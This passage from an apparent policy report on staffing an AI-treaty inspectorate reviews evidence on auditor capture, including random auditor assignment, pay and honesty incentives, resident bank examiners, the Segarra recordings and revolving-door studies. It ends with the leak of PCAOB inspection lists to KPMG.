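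In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random and bar those with family or financial ties to the plant, but leave fees to later guidelines. An agency chosen by the government must monitor the auditors' performance, but the clause assigning this duty does not mention random second measurements. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report is final. That may be reasonable when the government is policing private factories, but under an AI treaty governments would be among those inspected, and a similar clause would let them overrule the inspectors.

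### Trained auditors, familiar auditors

Gujarat's auditors mostly took standard measurements, whereas much AI inspection would depend on noticing things. The auditors that clothing brands and other companies send to check working conditions at their suppliers also have to notice things. In 2012, only weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

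Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, recount this case and analyse nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or less experience, when they were all male, or when a member had audited the same supplier before. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

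Managers of auditors told the researchers that auditors learn tricks with experience, such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day of the audit. But an auditor who returns to the same factory tends to recheck whatever mattered last time, and may grow friendly with the factory's managers.

This study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned the auditors or re-measured conditions. A factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the problems found on the first. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from those whose customers pay. The finding about payment is easier to believe because it agrees with the experiment. The finding about training is also plausible, since a factory has no obvious reason to be worse on the day a well-trained team arrives, unless the auditing firm sends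 its best-trained auditors to the worst factories.

If the findings on experience and repeat visits are both right, an inspectorate should keep experienced inspectors but move them between sites. With its seven-year limit on employment, the OPCW loses inspectors' experience along with their familiarity with particular sites. Moving inspectors also has a drawback, because each new team must learn how the site works. Where that takes a long time, as it does for an accountant learning a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. An inspector would probably need at least as long to learn an AI company's code and training methods.

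### Backchecks and random assignment in AI

Backchecks would work well for chip counts. If one team reports 10,000 chips in a hall and another finds 9,700 a week later, somebody has to explain the difference. A test of what a model can do is harder to repeat, because the company may have updated the model in the meantime. The first team would have to keep a sealed copy, and even then two honest teams may disagree.

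That makes it risky to tie an AI inspector's pay to agreement with a second team. In Gujarat both sides used the same instruments and procedures, so an auditor's best way to match the backcheck was to measure properly. An AI inspector could match it by running only the standard tests the second team was likely to run, and would have less reason to follow up something odd. It would be safer to use backchecks to repeat a random sample of the tests in inspectors' records and confirm that they had carried them out. The inspection body would then need another way to judge whether inspectors had chosen the right tests.

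Backchecks also detect bias more reliably when there are many measurements. A Gujarat team with its maximum of 15 plants, three visits to each and about seven pollutants per visit would produce about 315 readings a year, and a 20% backcheck would cover 63 of them. Over 63 comparisons, chance errors largely cancel out, so a habit of reporting low readings can be detected. An inspector who assesses three or four AI models a year gives a second team far less to compare.

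The second team must also be able to notice what the first one missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems, since two systems built on the same model are likely to share blind spots. If two auditors each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, that probability is 1% if the misses are uncorrelated but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, which makes the second audit much less useful. Human teams who all learned their methods at the same company could have this weakness too.

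Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified to take the same measurements. Far fewer groups can test the most advanced AI models, and a specialist in biological weapons cannot stand in for one in hacking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding experts with ties to the industry could make the pool too small. States' right to reject inspectors could shrink it further. If only three teams are qualified to inspect a company, it will soon know them all and can build friendly relations with each.

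## Recruitment experiments on pay and public service motivation

In an experiment in Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. That experiment changed the rules for people who were already auditors, whereas an AI inspectorate would first have to recruit its staff and decide how much to offer them. The best engineers will stay in industry if the pay is low, but high pay may attract people who care mainly about money and might sell a favourable report.

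Public service motivation is the wish to do a job for the good it does others. Three field experiments have tested whether better pay or prospects drive away people who have it. In Mexico and Zambia, better offers brought in abler recruits who were no less motivated. In Uganda, an advertisement for high earnings put motivated people off. But an AI inspectorate would have to compete with employers who pay several times as much, which none of the recruiters in these experiments did.

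### Higher pay in Mexico

In 2011 Mexico's federal government recruited 350 agents to find out and report which public services people lacked in 167 poor municipalities, many troubled by drug violence. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. People who answered the advertisement learned the salary from a telephone operator, and it depended on where they had seen the ad. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, in 65 randomly chosen towns and 3,750 pesos in another 41.

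The 2,254 people who came to the screening session took a three-hour exam. It included a short intelligence test, a personality questionnaire and a standard scale of public service motivation, on which people agree or disagree with 40 statements such as "Politics is a dirty word".

Applicants in the higher-paying towns had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than applicants in the lower-paying towns. They solved half a puzzle more, out of 12, on the intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on the motivation scale, but the difference was only just statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that higher pay did not reduce applicants' motivation. About 51% said they had done charity work in the past year, compared with 61% in the lower-paying towns, but they offered slightly more to a shared pot in a hypothetical cooperation game.

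Higher pay also filled more posts. The government made offers to randomly chosen eligible applicants, and about 43% accepted at the lower salary and 58% at the higher one. The higher-paying towns also had 26% more applicants, though that could be chance. Combining the two differences, a third more pay brought in about 70% more recruits (1.26 × 1.35 ≈ 1.70). Pay mattered most for unattractive postings. When the job was more than 200 km from home, about a quarter of the people recruiters reached accepted the lower salary, and about 80% accepted the higher one. An inspectorate that has to station people abroad or beside a remote data centre could have similar trouble filling those posts at low pay.

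Dal Bó and colleagues did not follow the recruits into their jobs, so they could not tell whether the more able ones worked better. They did try to measure honesty, using exam questions about whether "laws are meant to be broken" and how likely a neighbour, a policeman or a stranger would be to return a lost wallet with the money still in it. Pay made no detectable difference to the answers. That is mildly reassuring for an inspectorate, but a dishonest applicant can easily guess which answers an employer wants.

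### Career prospects in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government began hiring community health assistants, who visit rural households and refer sick people to clinics. Volunteers and charities had done most of this work before. The new assistants would be civil servants who could train as nurses or doctors, and officials worried that ambitious recruits would care less about the villages.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with recruitment posters in 48 districts. Posters in half the districts, chosen at random, used the phrase "gain skills and boost your career". Posters in the other half read, "Want to serve your community?" None mentioned pay.

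Once hired, everyone learned the same facts about promotion and trained together for a year. Any later difference in their work should come from who applied and who got the job, because the two groups faced the same incentives. The researchers checked this by asking each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others did. Twenty-two months later, the two groups' answers no longer differed significantly.

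The recruits attracted by the career posters did better work. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. Ashraf and colleagues took these figures from three independent sources (field reports, clinic records and their own household survey), so better form-filling alone is unlikely to explain the differences.

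The officials were partly right, because the average applicant in the career districts was more able but less concerned with helping others. But the hiring panels mostly chose the most able applicants, who were just as public-spirited in the career districts as in the other districts.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what able people give up when they apply. Suppose the job's pay and prospects are worth 100 to anyone who takes it. Someone who could earn 150 elsewhere will apply only if helping people is worth at least 50 to them. If better prospects raise the job's value to 130, that person will apply even if helping people is worth only 20 to them, so applicants at that level of ability become less motivated on average. But someone who could earn 180 may now apply, if helping people is worth at least 50 to them. An employer who hires from the top of the pool therefore gets an abler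 recruit who is as motivated as before, while one who hires at random may get a less motivated recruit.

Few of the recruits used the career ladder. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training, and three had received places and study leave.

### High advertised earnings in Uganda

BRAC, a large development charity, recruits women in Ugandan villages as part-time health promoters. They receive no pay for giving health advice and checking on pregnant women and new mothers, but they earn money by selling soap, medicines and household goods at a small profit. Their incomes vary widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise the job in several ways.

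Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what applicants expected to earn. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes three versions of the recruitment leaflet. One told women they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another up to 30,000, and the third at least 7,000. These were roughly the highest, average and lowest earnings of existing promoters. The job was the same in every village.

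Deserranno reports in *Does higher pay attract better applicants?* that the high pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low figure. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the high figure. In a separate group of villages, researchers asked women what they thought the job involved. About 40% of those who saw the low figure thought the job put making money ahead of improving health, and the high figure raised this share by 7 percentage points. The high figure did not change how hard or how many hours women expected to work.

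Promoters who answered the low-pay leaflet did better work and visited more households. Those who answered the high-pay leaflet were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

Deserranno attributes this to motivation, and there is evidence for that. Promoters who had volunteered before, or who gave more to a health charity when she offered them the chance, were less likely to quit. But disappointment probably played a part too. A woman who joined after seeing 200,000 shillings advertised would have earned about 30,000 on average. Deserranno also found, according to Ashraf and colleagues, that promoters who earned less than they expected were more likely to drop out. Advertising the top of the range may therefore have caused some of the damage.

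BRAC has since changed its recruitment and now emphasises that the job is voluntary work.

### Why the results differ

One difference between the experiments is what the offer told applicants about the job. BRAC was new to the Ugandan villages, and the job combined health care and sales, so high earnings suggested that sales came first. Zambia's health assistants had nothing to sell, and both versions of the poster described a year's training in community health. The Mexican advertisement was for work with poor communities, so a higher salary gave applicants less reason to suspect a commercial purpose.

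Recruiters also chose differently in the two countries. Zambia's panels picked the ablest applicants, who also tended to be the more public-spirited. In Uganda, a BRAC officer chose one woman from only two or three applicants, so each motivated woman who did not apply was a serious loss.

The effect of higher pay also depends on whether ability and motivation go together in the population. Dal Bó and colleagues show that if the two are unrelated, higher pay should lower the average applicant's motivation, because less motivated people will also apply. If able people tend to be more motivated, higher pay can raise both, as it seems to have done in Mexico. Nobody knows whether ability and motivation go together among engineers who could inspect frontier AI companies.

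Better recruitment does not always improve a public service. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied farm advisers in Sierra Leone in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*. They found that community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference, but reported "no good news" on recruitment.

These experiments suggest that an AI inspectorate should state its purpose plainly in job advertisements, offer a respectable career, and attract enough applicants to be selective. They provide much less guidance on how much to pay. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and about half of the Zambians who were qualified to apply had no paid work. Experienced AI engineers are in a very different position, and the effect of a one-third pay rise shows little about how to compete with an employer who pays four times as much.

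### Who wants a government job?

Being public-spirited is not quite the same as being honest. Hanna and Wang tested honesty more directly in India, where many officials take bribes or skip work. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest student would average 147 points and exceed about 172 only 1% of the time. An early draft of the study, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), reports that 34% of the students claimed totals in that top 1% range.

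Students who cheated on a task were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Among 165 government nurses given the same task, those with above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. The nurses' answers to questions about bribery and how to succeed in a job did not predict which of them would be absent, so an inspectorate would learn little by asking applicants whether they disapprove of corruption.

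In Denmark, where corruption is rare, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite. The more honest students preferred public service, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private work. The researchers concluded that higher public-sector salaries would attract more dishonest candidates.

The Indian and Danish results are consistent if people consider how much cheating a job allows. An Indian official may be able to supplement a modest salary with bribes or unearned days off, which makes the job more attractive to a cheat. A Danish official has fewer such chances, and the private sector there pays more. This explanation is plausible, but the countries differ in many other ways, and Wang told The Harvard Crimson that the Indian results do not necessarily apply elsewhere (*Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service*, 2013).

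If the explanation is right, checking inspectors' work also affects who applies. AI inspectors would see commercial secrets worth a lot of money, so without good checks the job might attract the kind of person who cheated in Bangalore.

Hanna and Wang also thought that choosing the most able candidates might let in more cheats, because an able person who turns down a good private salary must expect something else from government work, either the satisfaction of serving or bribes. In their data, ability made no difference to cheating. They conclude in the published version, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), that screening for ability would leave the average tendency to corruption unchanged.

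### How much pay keeps an inspector honest

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that a government could stop its enforcers from taking bribes by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose that extra pay if they were caught and fired.

Suppose an inspector earns *w* a year and would earn *w*₀ elsewhere if dismissed. A false report would gain the inspector *b* if undetected, and the chance of detection is *p*. An inspector who is caught loses both the job and the gain.

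An honest inspector earns *w*. One who files a false report has a 1 − *p* chance of ending up with *w* + *b*, and a *p* chance of ending up with *w*₀. Honesty therefore pays at least as well if

*w* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*) + *p w*₀.

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*w* from both sides gives *pw* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b* + *pw*₀, and dividing by *p* and rearranging gives

*w* − *w*₀ ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is what the inspector would lose if dismissed. The right side grows with the bribe and shrinks as detection improves. For a chemical weapons inspector who earns $100,000 and could earn $70,000 elsewhere, the $30,000 difference offsets a $10,000 bribe if the chance of detection is at least 25%. If the inspector could keep the bribe even after being caught, the required difference at a 25% chance of detection would rise to *b*/*p*, or $40,000.

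For AI inspectors, the left side would probably be negative. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the best-paid arms inspectors earn $130,000 and senior AI engineers at least $500,000, though they give no source for either figure. The two figures are not quite comparable, because international officials generally pay no national income tax on their salaries, while AI engineers pay tax and often receive much of their pay in shares that can lose value. But these differences are too small to close the gap. Even if tax took half of a $500,000 salary, the engineer would keep almost twice what the best-paid inspector earns.

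With *w* at $130,000 and *w*₀ at $500,000, the inspector would earn $370,000 a year more after dismissal. With *w* at $80,000 and *w*₀ at $3 million, the other ends of their ranges, the difference is $2.92 million. No bribe is small enough to satisfy the condition, because the condition's right side cannot fall below zero. An inspectorate that relied on pay and the threat of dismissal would have to pay a premium over industry salaries. The condition gives these figures for a gain of $100,000 and outside pay of $500,000.

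| Chance of detection | Premium over outside pay | Inspector's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $1.4 million |
| 25% | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| 80% | $25,000 | $525,000 |

A body with about as many inspectors as the OPCW, which has 100, would spend $60 million a year on salaries of $600,000 each. Rich governments could afford that, but they might struggle to justify paying inspectors more than the ministers who appoint them. An inspector could also gain far more than $100,000 by favoring a company, especially if the reward were a well-paid job there.

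The condition also assumes that the inspectorate never dismisses an honest inspector by mistake. If an honest inspector faces a chance *q* of wrongful dismissal, the required premium becomes *b*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*). With a 50% chance of catching a false report and a 25% chance of dismissing an honest inspector, the premium doubles. AI inspectors would be more exposed to wrongful dismissal than inspectors who weigh plutonium, because their findings are easier to dispute.

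### Engineers who accept a pay cut

Some engineers would take the inspectorate's job despite the lower pay. A person who gives up $500,000 to earn $130,000 must value the job's other rewards at $370,000 a year or more, and would lose those too if dismissed. If *m* is the value of those rewards, the condition becomes *w* + *m* − *w*₀ ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*. An engineer who values the other rewards at $400,000 has only $30,000 a year to lose, while one who values them at $600,000 has $230,000 to lose.

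This gives the inspectorate a reason to raise salaries even if it cannot match what the companies pay. At $250,000, each of these engineers would have another $120,000 to lose. Higher pay would also attract people who care less about the work, so the inspectorate would need enough applicants to be selective, as Zambia's hiring panels were.

However, the "something else" may be the hope of a better job afterwards, a second salary from an intelligence service, or shares in a company that a lenient report would help, rather than public spirit. The inspectorate would have to ask engineers about outside income and shareholdings and verify their answers. A dice game would be a poor substitute, because applicants who knew it decided hiring would report believable numbers. Even among the Indian nurses, the game revealed only a modest difference between groups, which is not enough to judge one person.

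Penalties can also apply after an inspector leaves the job. Governments could make it a crime to file a deliberately false report, or AI companies could agree not to hire anyone who had filed one. Suppose a hiring ban cut a dismissed inspector's outside pay from $500,000 to $100,000. An inspector earning $130,000 would then lose $30,000 a year if dismissed. With a 50% chance of detection, that would outweigh a $30,000 bribe but not a $100,000 one. The company that gained from the false report would have the most reason to break the ban.

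Becker and Stigler proposed that enforcers post a bond, which they would forfeit for misconduct and get back if they retired honestly. An inspectorate could do something similar by holding back part of each year's pay until a few years after the inspector leaves. If it held back $50,000 a year, an inspector who served seven years would have $350,000 at stake by the end. This would help most in an inspector's last months, when dismissal would otherwise cost them little pay.

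Heavy penalties would be dangerous if governments controlled them. A state that disliked a finding could accuse the inspector of lying and try to have the money withheld, so an independent tribunal would have to rule before any inspector lost money. Inspectors would also need to know that an honest mistake would not cost them their savings, or they might avoid reporting anything uncertain.

Checking inspectors' work helps even when they don't fear dismissal. If a second team is likely to find the missing chips or rerun the test, a false report may protect the company for only a few weeks. The company then has less reason to pay for one, so checking reduces *b* as well as raising *p*.

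## Resident bank examiners and inspectors who leave for the firms they inspect

Inspectors of AI companies may spend months working beside the people they inspect, and many could later earn far more by joining those companies. American bank supervisors have long faced both problems. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to these resident examiners. Many examiners who leave the New York Fed go on to work in finance.

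Working inside a bank helps examiners learn early what it is doing, but it can make them reluctant to upset people they see every day. The evidence on how the prospect of later jobs affects overseers is more divided. Some favour the particular firm that will hire them, while others seem to work harder because a reputation for toughness or expertise helps them find a job.

### Working inside the bank

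The New York Fed is one of 12 regional Reserve Banks in the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, whose Board of Governors sits in Washington. In 2017 the New York Fed supervised nine of the 13 financial firms that the Fed considered most important to the economy, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase.

Much of the work is "continuous monitoring", according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Examiners meet the bank's managers regularly and read the reports the bank produces for its own executives. If something looks wrong, they can study it more closely or open a formal examination of, say, how the bank approves loans.

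A resident examiner who reads the same internal report every month can notice when a warning disappears and knows whom to ask, while an inspector who comes once a year sees the bank after it has had time to prepare. But the resident examiner depends on the bank for the report, and often for an explanation of what it means. The GAO lists this dependence among the causes of capture, along with the shared outlook that repeated contact can create. Officials at all four Reserve Banks that supervise the largest firms told the GAO that frequent contact could compromise examiners' objectivity.

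### Beim's report on the New York Fed

David Beim, a former banker who taught finance at Columbia University, studied the New York Fed twice. In 1997 he suggested that it monitor banks continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked him to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could question anyone about anything, on condition that the results stayed secret.

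Beim concluded that the main obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers softened findings as they passed through layers of review. The managers stationed at the banks acted as gatekeepers and sometimes protected the banks from the Fed's own specialists. Staff had noticed risks building before the crisis and given long presentations about them, but the meetings ended without anyone deciding what to do.

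One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of his report, and he refused. It is one person's impression, but if capture sets in that quickly, a rule that moves examiners every few years would come much too late to prevent it.

Beim thought that the deference came partly from an ordinary wish to get on with people one sees every day. He urged the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts, even if some might be disruptive, and to assess staff each year on their willingness to contradict the boss. Dudley thanked him and never raised the matter with him again. In 2011, a commission investigating the crisis released the report among hundreds of other documents, and it received almost no attention.

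### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience of helping banks comply with regulations, was the kind of examiner Beim had recommended. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011, placed her at Goldman Sachs, and fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014.

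The recordings show that resident examiners can learn of a questionable deal before it closes but may do little about it. On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman told the New York Fed's resident team about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that closed two days later. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which would help Santander appear to meet new capital requirements early. Michael Silva, who led the team, called the deal "legal but shady".

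Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the New York Fed's agreement. When the team asked, a Goldman executive said the clause was for Goldman's benefit and did not oblige it to seek approval, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that they had pushed too hard and might discourage Goldman from telling them about such things in future. This caution was hard to justify, because banks must provide the information the Fed asks for. But examiners do depend on a bank's goodwill to hear about a deal before it closes, because they can't request documents about a deal they don't know exists.

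The team held back for legal reasons as well as out of deference. The New York Fed's chief lawyer had told Silva not to claim powers the Fed did not have, and Silva himself thought the deal was probably legal. More courageous examiners would have had the same legal powers, but they might have pursued Segarra's suspicion that Goldman had skipped checks against money laundering.

Segarra was fired after a dispute about whether Goldman had a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. After nearly seven months of work on the question, she had concluded that it did not. A Goldman executive had told examiners that there was no single policy, and specialists stationed at other banks agreed that Goldman's rules fell short. Then a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva pressed her to say that Goldman had the beginnings of a policy but had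 to improve it dramatically. She refused, and he fired her a week later.

The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra only for poor performance. Goldman said her claim was wrong and that it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge ruled that the law Segarra relied on did not apply and dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right. ProPublica showed the code to two former bank examiners, who both said anonymously that it did not meet the Fed's guidance. In the recordings, Segarra interrupts people and can be blunt, which supports some of the complaints about her manner.

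Segarra chose what to record, and the quarrel was partly about wording, so the tapes cannot settle whether her dismissal was unfair. They are much better evidence of how the New York Fed handled disagreement. Segarra had offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. That would have recorded what she found and who changed it. Silva wanted her to change the finding herself, which would have left no sign of the disagreement. He had helped Beim with his inquiry, so he knew the criticism of the New York Fed's culture well.

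### What the Fed changed

Two months after the recordings came out, a Senate committee questioned Dudley. Senator Elizabeth Warren told him to fix the problem "or we need to get someone who will", according to the New York Times' *New York Fed Is Criticized on Oversight* (2014).

In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) answered that the New York Fed had already acted on many of Beim's recommendations. He said it had hired more specialists and begun to assess examiners on whether they voiced their views. Examiners had to move to another bank after three to five years, and they spent more time at headquarters and less at the banks.

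A national committee, on which the New York Fed held only three of 16 seats, had also taken over the most important decisions about the largest banks. A subordinate committee approved examination plans and made the significant supervisory decisions, so no single person or Reserve Bank could decide an important matter alone. The Fed also relied more on "horizontal" examinations, in which one team compares the same thing, such as reserves against losses, across several banks.

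These changes should make it harder for a bank to win over the people who judge it, because most of them never meet its staff. But Beim had complained that layers of review weakened findings, and the new committees added a layer. Whether review strengthens or weakens a finding probably depends on whether the committee sees the examiner's original version. The Fed created the committee in 2010, a year before Segarra arrived, but it did not prevent the argument over her finding.

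A later review by the Fed found that 95% of the staff it interviewed felt able to raise a different opinion but that there was no formal process for doing so, according to beSpacific, a blog that carried the announcement. The percentage is hard to trust, since staff who are afraid of their employer may not tell its reviewers. The title of a November 2016 report by the Fed's inspector general, *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views*, indicates that the inspector general still thought the Fed could do more to make employees willing to speak. American Banker's *Watchdog Finds 'Significant Variability' in Oversight Between Fed Banks* quotes the inspector general's advice that the New York Fed should give more recognition to staff who share their views.

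Other American bank regulators have had similar weaknesses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, required its teams to delete drafts of key documents, according to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*. Without the drafts, an outsider cannot tell whether a manager softened a finding. In 2024 the GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, did not regularly rotate the case managers who oversaw large banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

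When the Fed moves an examiner who understands trading risk from Goldman to JPMorgan, it loses only what that person knew about Goldman, whereas the OPCW loses the inspector entirely when its tenure limit is reached. An AI inspectorate could rotate its staff as the Fed does if there were enough companies to move people between and the companies' methods were similar enough.

### Where examiners go when they leave

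The GAO collected records on examiners who worked on the largest financial firms between 2011 and July 2016.

| | New York Fed | All four Reserve Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners employed | 514 | 682 |
| Hired from the financial industry | 131 | 184 |
| Left the Reserve Bank | 143 | 198 |
| Left for the financial industry | 69 | 80 |
| Of these, joined one of the largest supervised firms | 34 | 37 |
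| Left without naming a new employer | 54 | 71 |

At least 40% of those who left the four Reserve Banks went into finance (80 of 198). The share would be 76% if everyone who named no employer also went into finance, but some of them had retired. The GAO counted law firms, accountants and consultants that mainly serve financial clients as part of the industry. Moves into the industry were common, but the figures do not show whether examiners went easy on the firms that hired them.

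The gaps also weakened the Fed's own precautions. When an examiner leaves for a bank they examined in the past year, the Fed is supposed to review that year's work for signs of favouritism. Yet two of the four Reserve Banks did not systematically record where departing examiners went. The Fed's board pointed out that the GAO had found no evidence of capture. The GAO replied that it had not looked for any, because its job was to review the precautions.

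### Favours for a future employer

To detect favours, researchers need to know how the overseer would have treated the firm without the prospect of a job. Credit ratings allow a good comparison because several agencies often rate the same company. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia identified analysts who left a rating agency for a company they had rated, then compared those analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies.

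Before they changed jobs, the departing analysts began to rate their future employers more generously than the other agencies did. The average difference was only a fraction of one step on the rating scale, but that can matter to a company on the border between investment grade and junk. The analysts did not rate other companies more generously, so they were probably not just optimists, though an analyst may have joined a company because they already thought highly of it.

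Many patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office later join firms that file applications on behalf of inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann used about a million decisions to compare how the same examiners treated applications from the firms that later hired them and from other firms. The examiners approved their future employers' applications roughly ten percentage points more often.

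Much of this leniency went to firms that might have hired the examiner but did not, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Fondness for a particular firm would not explain that pattern. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications rather than recognized better ones. Barring examiners from joining firms they have dealt with would not remove their incentive to please a whole group of possible employers.

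### Toughness as a qualification

A regulator who is good at the job can also attract employers. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues tested this at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) follows the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers measured how aggressively the SEC pursued each case by the damages it recovered relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant.

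Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than those who did not, though a subset of the lawyers showed signs of leniency. Able lawyers may also win more cases and get more job offers, so the prospect of a private job may not have made anyone work harder. But if favours were common, the lawyers who left should have had weaker results on average, not stronger ones.

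David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion about bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They used a large sample of published CVs to compare moves in and out of regulation across American states and over time. Modestly more regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense. If regulators were being lenient to get jobs at banks, more should have left when enforcement was weak.

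The researchers suggest that strict and complicated regulation makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks. This would discourage leniency but could give regulators a reason to prefer rules that only they can explain. The study cannot detect a favour that one examiner does for one bank, because it compares totals for states.

The same person can work hard and still do favours for a future employer. Elisabeth Kempf studied credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's, many of whom left for investment banks. Those who left had been more accurate than their colleagues, except when they rated securities that their future employers had helped to issue.

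An important difference between the studies is who does the hiring. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has good reason to hire a lawyer who beat such companies in court, and tough enforcement brings it clients. A company that wants a better credit rating has less to gain from an analyst's strictness. The most likely future employers of an AI inspector are the companies under inspection, so the inspector's position would be closer to the credit analyst's. An inspector might still do thorough work to impress the industry in general, but the industry may consist of only five or six frontier developers.

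### One bank, two supervisors

Supervisors can differ greatly in how strictly they judge the same firm, even when no job offer is in prospect. Many American banks are licensed by a state instead of the federal government, and state and federal supervisors take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this timetable to compare the two. Because the turns are fixed in advance, a bank cannot choose the gentler supervisor in a bad year, and the federal supervisor does not come only when there is trouble.

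Federal and state supervisors both rate banks from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans, larger reserves against losses and lower profits when the federal supervisor was in charge. The supervisor therefore affected what banks admitted about their own condition as well as the ratings they received.

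A stricter supervisor is not necessarily right, but the states whose supervisors were most lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, which suggests that leniency let problems grow. The researchers attributed the difference partly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and partly to a lack of resources. They found little evidence that the revolving door explained it. Most banks in the study were much smaller than those with resident examiners, so the doubling may not apply to a firm like Goldman.

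Alternation works like a slow backcheck. The American researchers had thousands of banks to study, but inspectors of AI companies would need many companies or many years to separate the teams' habits from changes in the companies themselves. If American and Chinese officials took turns, comparing their findings would also show little about ordinary leniency, because each side would be suspected of favouring its own country's companies.

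### The inspection lists that reached KPMG

Inspectors who leave for the firms they inspect can also undermine inspection by taking confidential plans with them. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The PCAOB examines only a small selection of each firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspection, so the firm has to do all of them properly.

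In its 2014 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about half of the audits it examined at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped to inspect it. He copied confidential documents before he left the PCAOB and, soon after joining KPMG, told his new superiors which audits the PCAOB would inspect that year. According to the SEC, one of them reminded him that KPMG now paid his salary.

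Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, joined KPMG a few months later. Her friend Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, passed her the list of audits it would inspect in 2016. KPMG had already signed those audits but was still within the period allowed for completing the files, so a group of partners secretly had some of the work reviewed again. In early 2017 Wada, whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion, sent Holder that year's list and his CV, hoping for a job at KPMG.

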